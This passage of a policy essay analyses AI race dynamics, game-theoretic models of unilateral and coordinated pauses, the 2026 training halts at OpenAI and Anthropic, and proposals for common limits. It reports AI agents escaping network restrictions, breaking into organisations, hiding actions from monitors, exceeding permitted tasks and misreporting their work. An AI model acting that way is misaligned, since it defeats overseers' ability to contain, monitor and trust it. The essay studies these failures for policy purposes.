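Suppose B thinks A will stop with probability p. Stopping is then worth 4p to B, and continuing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so B should stop if p is more than one half. An unconditional promise helps even if A could delete it. If B thinks there is a 60 percent chance that A will keep its word, stopping is worth 2.4 and continuing 2.2. If A then rewrites its policy and B's estimate falls to 40 percent, stopping is worth 1.6 and continuing 1.8, so B continues, as the critics fear.

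A conditional promise can also work in an assurance game, but two such promises can produce a deadlock. If developer A will stop only on strong evidence that developer B is stopping, and B has the same rule, both keep going while each waits for the other. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals has this weakness, since it depends on evidence that the company admits it will often lack.

The last table describes a rival that would rather race than have both sides stop.

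| Rival prefers the race | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 1 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |

If A promises unconditionally to stop, it gets 0, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If A offers to stop only if B does, B refuses, because it prefers the 2 points from a race to the 1 point from a joint stop. The offer leaves A no worse off but has no effect. To get B to stop, someone has to change its scores, for example through a law that takes more than 3 points from any developer that continues. B would then stop whatever A did, and A would prefer to stop as well.

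Karnofsky says firmly that today's race is not a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies would treat a lone pause as an opportunity. But each player in a prisoner's dilemma also welcomes a lone pause by the other. The difference depends on whether those companies would refuse a joint pause that they could trust. Karnofsky seems to think they would, since he doesn't regard the race as a coordination problem at all. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's official explanation that it faces a collective action problem, though both could be true of different rivals. One unwilling company close to the frontier is enough to spoil an agreement among the rest. The support for Amodei's call suggests that several American companies at least want to appear to prefer a joint slowdown, though they gave up nothing by saying so.

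### What formal models find

The best-known formal model of the problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues credit it with first formalising how competition leads developers to skimp on safety, and report its finding that disaster becomes more likely when competitors know too much about each other's progress. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues present a more recent model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), in which dividing the same resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

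In both models the developers choose only once, so they can't respond to a rival's slowdown or punish its cheating. The models therefore offer little evidence about conditional promises.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop AI and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can develop AI. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face some risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm "paces" if it goes no faster than safety allows. Three quantities determine the result: g, the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed; α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits; and β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

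| Level of risk | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race, and permanent joint pacing cannot last |
| Between that and (1 − g)α | Either joint racing or joint pacing can last |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing can last, but racing at all times cannot |

In one of their examples g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. By their formulas, two level firms would each score 0.40 if both pace for ever and about 0.345 if both race. Now suppose one firm has a small lead and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, it scores 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing at once, because it loses its lead and gets only a temporary break from the risk. If the rival is instead willing to pace after catching up, the same slowdown leads both firms to safety. This is much like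 the assurance game, in that the leader can bring about the good result only if the rival is willing to join in.

Above the upper boundary, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, because the temporary relief from danger is worth more than the lost lead. The firms in the model care only about profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, restraint would be easier to sustain.

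The model assumes that both firms know how great the risk is. The grey zone matters because real developers may disagree about which row of the table they are in. A rival that believes the risk is low will race and think it is right to do so, and a promise from the leader will not change its estimate.

Secrecy makes joint pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see a rival's progress only once it deploys a model. With a six-month delay and g at 0.5, a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival can react. At moderate levels of risk, joint pacing may then last only if the delay is short enough. This appears to contradict the older finding that knowledge of rivals is dangerous. The findings probably differ because information about a rival has no effect except to increase the temptation to cut corners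 when firms choose only once, while firms that can respond to each other can also use it to detect cheating.

Roussel and colleagues model two states racing towards superintelligence, and their results include cases similar to all three payoff tables. Racing is the only stable outcome when the states are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. If they fear catastrophe more, the race can become an assurance game. In a case they call Subversion, the leader pauses even though the laggard races, because the leader is likely to win anyway and fears a disaster. This would be like raising A's score for stopping alone from 0 to 2 in the last payoff table. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it assumes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. But its model suggests that pausing alone makes sense when the lead is long and the danger is great.

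A lead may also last longer than it appears to. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a leading country and a follower that gets some of its progress by learning from the leader. When the leader halts, the follower gradually runs out of things to learn and has to rely on its own, slower research. If that research proceeds at a constant speed and a share s of the follower's progress had come from the leader, Gan's formula amounts to multiplying the lead by ln(1/(1 − s))/s. For a four-month lead this gives:

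| Share of progress that came from the leader | Months until the follower catches up |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| 50% | 5.5 |
| 80% | 8 |
| 90% | 10.2 |

The test scenario has B catching up in month 4, which in effect assumes that B learns nothing from A. A could fit nine months of safeguard work into that four-month lead only if B got about 85 percent of its progress from A's work. Nobody knows the real share. Gan's 81 percent is calculated from an assumed six-month lead and an assumed twelve-month catch-up, not measured.

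Gan's estimates of the risk of catastrophe partly support both sides. In the main version, the risk is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for twelve months, and 27 percent if both do. That makes a lone pause look nearly as good as a joint one, as long as it ends before the follower catches up. But some rules that make the leader's own development safer raise the total risk, because they slow the leader at a late stage, when the follower can catch up and have very capable systems that were developed less carefully.

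These percentages apply to a hypothetical scenario and are not forecasts. In the scenario, unpaused development has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and the first country to finish removes the danger for everyone. Without the assumption about the first country, the risk with a two-year joint pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent.

### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund compared three courses and preferred dropping the promise openly to pausing or using the escape clause. Their ranking depends heavily on their view that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If there had been a fair chance that Anthropic would pause, the old promise could have influenced a rival in an assurance game, and dropping it would have given up that influence.

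Few people defend the escape clause. Karnofsky doubts that using it would cause any public alarm, because danger in the grey zone is so hard to prove. He expects other developers would instead learn that they can scrap a promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient without anyone reacting.

As a fourth option, Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy in force and holding the new one ready until the escape clause was needed. He says this would not obviously have been wrong, but staff would have had two incompatible plans for safety work, one with goals they thought unreachable. Changing the policy at the last moment would also have made the company look much more like it was abandoning its principles under pressure.

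All four courses treat the pause as open-ended, lasting until the safeguards are ready, which Karnofsky thought could take years. His arguments are strongest against that kind of pause and weaker against a short one. A developer with a four-month lead could promise to halt for one month if it reached a threshold without safeguards, and to publish its evidence during that month. It would still be ahead at the end, and it could keep the promise without knowing anything about its rivals, though people might still accuse it of raising a false alarm.

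## The pauses of 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their most important work without waiting for a rival to do the same. The table lists the main halts by announcement date.

| Announced | What stopped | For how long | Did a written threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: work on its model Astra that fell short of new security requirements | Until each piece of work met them | Partly |
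| 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | No |
| 18 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Unclear |
| 31 August | Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | No |
| 25 September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | At most 11 days, until 1 October | No |
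| 28 September | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | No published one |
| 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January | No |
| 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse | No |

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model gets its basic abilities from a huge body of data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and its developer rewards good results.

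### OpenAI's summer halts

OpenAI first responded to the July break-in at Hugging Face by halting frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. As it explained on 18 August, it soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI halted some work on Astra, a model it was preparing for release, for a different reason. Early evidence suggested that Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, might have reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. That level restricts development as well as release. The halt covered only the Astra work that did not meet OpenAI's new security requirements, and a significant number of workloads were still on hold eleven days later. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*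 (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI's halt came closer than any other that year to matching a written pause rule. OpenAI acted earlier than the rule required, since it did not conclude that Astra was Critical until 1 September. It also stopped only some development, which the framework allows once the company has specified the safeguards and they reduce the risk enough.

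During the two-week pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. The company used the time to harden its research systems, attack them to find weaknesses and extend its monitoring. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it paused because of a combination of the break-in, the evidence about Astra and its own rapid progress, but no capability threshold required it to do so.

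OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. It wanted to train and test at a smaller scale first to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted the run on 28 August but did not say when the hold had begun. If the hold began when OpenAI announced the break-in, on 21 July, it lasted a little over five weeks. The larger runs were for future versions of Astra, so the Critical rules may have applied to them, but OpenAI said the reason for the hold was that the training environment needed higher safety and security standards. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

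### Anthropic's turn

On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Yet when OpenAI paused, Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

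Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pause did not cover lower-risk training. Anthropic said it took these steps to improve alignment and security after the summer's incidents. No threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy appears to have required either one.

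Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who had criticised the company's 2025 framework, wrote in Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He added that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing, and OpenAI soon had another containment failure.

### OpenAI's September pause

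On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past its network restrictions and contacted a chatbot on the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run. It then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, in the words that NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes. (Inference means running a trained model.)

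It isn't clear whether the phrase about tools limits the whole list or only inference. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported a halt to training of the latest models. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* described a much smaller pause, a halt to training on tasks that involve external tools.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It said the pause had lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which means it was counting from the incident on 20 September. The wider pause started later, and lasted six days if it began with the announcement on 25 September. Customers apparently kept their access throughout, since OpenAI mentioned only training and internal use when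 it described the restart.

OpenAI had made resuming conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap and on more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find their weaknesses. Teams of AI agents carried out these attacks, and some escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access for frontier training. Without the pause, training would have continued on systems with several undiscovered flaws.

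It is harder to say whether OpenAI resumed too early. The company reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take some effort, and the agents are persistent. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had also found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

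### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. It sometimes went beyond the task it had permission to do, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). This decision was separate from the training pause. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model in the September incident.

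The bar Jain mentioned does not seem to be a published threshold. The Preparedness Framework does require safeguards against a Critical model's own misbehaviour, so it might have blocked the release if management had wanted to go ahead, but OpenAI did not cite this requirement as its reason. The older GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have released GPT-6.1 Astra since.

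### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in his second essay on pacing that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next flagship from November to January. This delay of at least six weeks was the longest of the 2026 pauses, and no incident prompted it. Amodei wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment. The company had decided "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

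Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable had already moved to safety, security and related teams, and more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated clusters.

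Anthropic adopted two smaller restrictions along with the delay. It put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could flag misuse better. If a newly trained model advanced the frontier, Anthropic also would not use it for research on more capable successors during the model's first 14 days, except for safety work.

Anthropic's management chose all of this. It decided on the delay before it declared, on 10 November, that it had met the threshold on which the promises in Appendix A depend. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October disclosed a decision to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month".

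The same critic asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the pause happened, since no outsider saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. He does believe that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is better evidence than an essay alone would be, but outsiders still can't tell how firm the November date was, and a company could appear to delay training by first setting an unrealistic start date.

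### Written triggers and real ones

Under the policies of 2023 to 2025, tests were supposed to reveal a danger before anyone came to harm. In 2026, only the August halt of Astra work happened that way. The two-week pause, Anthropic's August halt and the September pause all came after models had taken actions their developers had not authorised.

OpenAI has partly conceded the mismatch. Most of the framework it was rewriting dates from 2023, as Axios reported in August, and the company wanted an approach that goes further. But OpenAI also misjudged the model involved in the July break-in. Jakub Pachocki said the company had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A better-written threshold wouldn't have helped if OpenAI had wrongly placed the model below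 it.

One advantage of using incidents as triggers is that nobody has to argue about whether an agent can break into another company once it has done so. Karnofsky feared that a company that paused in the grey zone would look deluded, but OpenAI didn't when it stopped, because the break-in had already happened. The drawback is that someone has to be harmed first, which would be far too late in the case of a biological weapon.

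Pauses after an incident also tend to be short, because an incident points to a particular fault. OpenAI could look for the hole in its network filter, fix it and resume. A finding that a model might help a novice obtain a weapon doesn't give engineers a specific fault to fix, and the safeguards may take months or years.

OpenAI's rule for individual runs shows that even a precise trigger depends on people acting in time. In August the company wrote that it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was a false alarm. Five weeks later, in September, the automatic cut-off did not work, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If that alert had the highest priority, they took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

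### Repairing a fault or spending a lead

OpenAI's two-week pause, its September pause and Anthropic's August halt were mainly to repair failures in the companies' own containment. A company with such a failure would have to stop even if it were far behind its rivals, because carrying on could mean more break-ins, lawsuits and an angry government. The companies deserve some credit for pausing, since a company can also hide a fault or patch it while training continues. But these pauses are weak evidence about whether a leader would give up an advantage that it could safely keep.

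The hold on OpenAI's largest run is a mixed case. OpenAI restarted other training first and held this run until it had more evidence of alignment, which seems to have taken longer than the repair alone required. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is also mixed. A company might withhold an assistant that misreports its own work for purely commercial reasons, because customers don't want one. But Jain described a trade-off, since the model had also become less inclined to abandon difficult tasks, which customers do want, and OpenAI lost that improvement by shelving it.

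Anthropic's November delay is the year's best example of a developer postponing a more capable model to do safety work that no accident had forced on it. Some of that work was overdue maintenance, judging by the 18,000 vulnerabilities. It is also unclear whether Anthropic was ahead of its rivals. Google claimed first place on one index of coding agents for a model it released on 18 November. If Anthropic was level with its rivals, the delay put it behind them, which is a bigger sacrifice than giving up a lead but harder to repeat.

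An earlier case more clearly involved a lead. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up much of its lead by doing so. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause that same February, so it withheld Mythos without the promise in force. It had apparently never delayed a model under that promise. This counts against the idea that only a binding rule can produce restraint, although a developer that holds back a finished model can still train the next one.

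### What the companies said they lost

Neither company has published a full account. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as what it monitors. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's release slipped by "a certain number of weeks". IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI also permanently abandoned the model in the September incident, even though training had correctly penalised the model's behaviour.

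In early August, experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That figure leaves out staff time and delayed sales, so it isn't the full cost of the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its restrictions on Astra would also block some of its customers' legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

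Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Amodei has also claimed that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this disadvantages it in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that outside pressure sometimes forces its decisions.

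Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced a six-week delay. The rise can't be read as investor approval, because the stock was joining a major index that day and index funds had to buy it. Still, companies that fear a sharp fall in their share price if they announce a similar delay now have one counterexample.

### What rivals did meanwhile

Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's 11-day pause and ten days after Amodei's first essay called for a slower pace. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on Amodei's proposals. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers in November. Anthropic also released two models on 9 November, when it had originally planned to be starting the pretraining run it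 postponed.

These releases are poor evidence that anyone took advantage of a pause. Developers had trained the models earlier, and OpenAI announced its September pause three days after Opus 5.5 came out. A rival that wanted to exploit a pause would move staff and computing power into its next training run, and outsiders wouldn't see the result for months. The releases do show that no pause immediately led to a matching one. OpenAI answered Amodei's November essay within hours with a statement about limits on superintelligence, but it did not respond with a delay of its own.

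Anthropic's reaction in August is also relevant to the hope that a pause will work as a warning. When a company pauses to repair its own systems, competitors can reply that theirs are fine. A delay without an incident is harder to dismiss in this way, but it gives others less reason to believe there is any danger. Politicians were no easier to persuade. In the week of OpenAI's September pause, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and he meant to keep it there.

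The timing of OpenAI's announcements would have made a coordinated response difficult in any case. OpenAI restarted on 1 October but did not report it until 23 October. A rival that had slowed down in sympathy and relied on OpenAI's public statements could have held back for three weeks after the restart.

### Karnofsky's doubt

Karnofsky, defending Anthropic's rewrite in February, doubted that any frontier company would make a significant unilateral pause under the old kind of policy. All the halts were unilateral, so whether they prove him wrong depends on whether they were significant and whether a policy caused them.

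Amodei considers six weeks substantial, given how short leads are. The four-month lead in the test scenario gives a rough scale. If developer A stopped all progress, the halts would use up this much of its lead:

| Halt | Length | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days at most | 9% |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning pause | 14 days | 11% |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | About 38 days, if it began on 21 July | 31% |
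| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 42 days at least | 34% |

The true shares are probably smaller, since each company kept other research going. A also needs nine months for its safeguards, and six weeks is less than a sixth of that. However, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a full stop of six weeks would now forgo as much progress as twelve weeks would have then.

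The two longest delays could therefore count as significant by industry standards, though not compared with the years-long pauses Karnofsky had in mind. But a written policy did not clearly cause either of them, and much of Astra's development continued during the halt that a policy did partly require. Karnofsky's doubt about what such policies can make a company do has held up so far. The broader reading, that companies won't slow down on their own at all, has held up less well. January will be a harder test for Anthropic, because Amodei has promised to extend the delay if the safety work isn't good enough, and only the company will know what standard it is applying.

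## Proposals for a slowdown that binds rivals too

Each of the 2026 halts left other developers free to carry on. Escape clauses address this by letting the careful developer carry on too. Several proposals instead aim to restrain all developers, through an agreement between companies, a shared technical limit or a law.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a detailed scheme of this kind in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

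1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers hear about the discovery and pause related work.
4. Developers analyse the capability and put adequate precautions in place.
5. They resume only once they have met certain safety thresholds.

An RSP can include every part of coordinated pausing except the notice to other developers and their duty to stop as well. Under an RSP, a leader that reports a dangerous capability starts losing its lead, but if its rivals must also stop, it keeps that lead and has less reason to hide the capability. The rivals may resent stopping over a capability that their own models don't have yet, and they may suspect the leader of failing its own model when a pause would suit it.

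Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it. Developers could instead agree collectively to pause under certain conditions, or share a single auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests. In the strictest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause. A shared auditor would ease the suspicion about the leader, because the leader would no longer evaluate its own models. Only the legal version binds developers that haven't agreed to it.

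### The July letter and the September plan

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Dario Amodei, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). A request like this leaves governments to decide what would trigger a slowdown, who would carry out inspections and what the penalties would be.

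Critics complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that developers could stop themselves. That is true, but in an assurance game a developer can sincerely want everyone to stop while refusing to stop alone. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical support for the letter's claim that AI is moving rapidly towards fully automated AI research.

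Amodei made a more specific proposal in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Hugging Face break-in had helped to change his mind. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, though he gave no calculation for this.

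"Pacing", as Amodei uses the word, doesn't mean halting training. Developers would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
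- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The embedded evaluators are the most developed part. They would check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting embedded evaluators and called on governments to require them at other companies. OpenAI then made the same commitment. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US administration and large AI companies, advocated similar steps.

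The evaluators' job is to check and report, and they have no power to stop a training run. They also depend on the company for access. Mowshowitz praises both companies for letting evaluators in but thinks neither has granted the full access it promised, because protecting trade secrets makes that expensive and awkward. The September plan sets no level at which the limits on progress would apply, and a company that refused them would lose nothing until a government stepped in.

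### Pachocki's common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, tried to supply a level in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of 22 November (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki proposes comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model processes a passage in pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the whole test, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction.

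OpenAI published its own scores, measured on internal code that it had kept out of training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* list the abilities associated with those scores. The middle column converts each score into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

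| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token | What OpenAI saw, or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 holds fluent conversations |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 makes productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50 to 51% | More transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

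Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone". His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the present tools may not last because advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it down.

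Pachocki thinks AI could set off a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that monitoring is unlikely to improve fast enough to keep up. He left the first limit to be set by a future industry standard. The plan would bind the developers that signed up, and The Vanguard USA noted that neither the essay nor TechCrunch's report on it described any other company agreeing. Microsoft soon published its own score, which is a step towards a common measure but not a promise to stop at a limit.

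### Amodei's outline for a federal law

On 30 November Amodei turned to legislation. He had already argued in June that transparency laws were no longer enough and that frontier models should go through technical testing, as aeroplanes do under the Federal Aviation Administration. Amodei now named five principles for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese news report, sets out what each would require of companies at or near the frontier:

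- Risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using one internally, as well as before release, and public reports of serious incidents.
- Tests and audits by a government agency or licensed third parties. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, its training or its use inside the company, following a clear procedure.
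- Embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's.
- A waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The agency could extend it.
- Safety and security standards that rise with a model's capability, with power to block the training or deployment of a model that falls short.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. It would start whenever a company finished a capable enough model, and no one would have to prove that the model was dangerous.

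The last principle would turn an if-then commitment into law. UA.News reports that Amodei also considered capping the computing power companies use to make models more capable, but preferred standards tied to capability, with an agency setting the thresholds. Unlike every company policy since 2023, such standards would let someone other than the developer decide that the developer must stop.

Mowshowitz supports most of the outline but asks how the tests and audits would constrain developers, since the major ones already test their models and bring in third parties. He also doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

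### OpenAI's answer on the same day

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their post a few hours after Amodei's. In it, OpenAI proposes that developers should have to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place" before moving past each of a series of capability thresholds. For the earliest threshold, the demonstration should focus on whether people can monitor the model.

The post also proposes evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which goes further than Pachocki's essay. People might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding, so solving alignment would not by itself remove the limits. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman called this a high-level idea and said that "the details will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman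 Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Many of those details concern enforcement. The post does not specify who would judge a demonstration or any penalty for going ahead without one. It invites every frontier developer to promise never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control, but a developer who made that promise could still disagree about when it applied.

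| Proposal | What starts a slowdown | Who checks | Who is bound | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Any participant's model fails its tests | Developers or a shared auditor | Participants, or everyone under a law | Public pressure, or legal enforcement |
| Employees' letter | For governments to decide | For governments to decide | Countries that join | For governments to decide |
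| Amodei, September | Limits still to be agreed | Embedded evaluators | Companies that commit, until governments act | Nothing until governments act |
| Pachocki | A model reaches a common limit before monitoring is ready | Not settled | Developers that commit | Not settled |
| Amodei, November | A powerful new model, an unacceptable risk or missing safeguards | An agency, licensed auditors and embedded evaluators | Frontier companies under US law | The agency can block the model |
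| OpenAI, November | A model reaches a threshold without enough safeguards | Not settled | Developers that adopt the standard | Not settled |

### A measure that rivals would accept

A common limit needs a measure that is comparable across companies, and perplexity isn't yet one, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total −ln p of 80. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 80, the models score 0.8 and 1.0 per token, so the first would seem much closer to a limit of 0.75.

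Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, suggested dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead, which removes this difference. Microsoft's score of 0.819 is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same tokens and, with OpenAI's permission, the same test. Suleyman called that access a special case.

A limit would also give developers close to it a reason to want a worse score. OpenAI's test consists of code, so a company could train on less code and appear further from the limit while its model improved at biology. A neutral body could reduce this problem by testing models on several kinds of text and keeping the texts secret.

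A more basic weakness of perplexity, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that it misses improvements made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just past GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

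Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, since some of the text is unpredictable for any model. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only a fifth if the floor is 0.3. OpenAI's table of abilities can't be used to decide where a limit should go, because, as Pachocki admits, nobody could have foreseen which abilities would appear at which score.

Perplexity may still be better than the obvious alternative, a limit on computing power. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus pointed out that much of the recent acceleration has come from more efficient use of computing power, which such a limit would not restrict. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric for many possible pacing schemes. Mowshowitz thinks scores would be useful even before anyone can compare them across companies, because they show how fast each company is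 moving. He wants Anthropic to publish its own, though Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capabilities. He also thinks securities law may make publication risky before 14 December, when the quiet period after Anthropic's stock market listing ends.

### Models that stay inside the company

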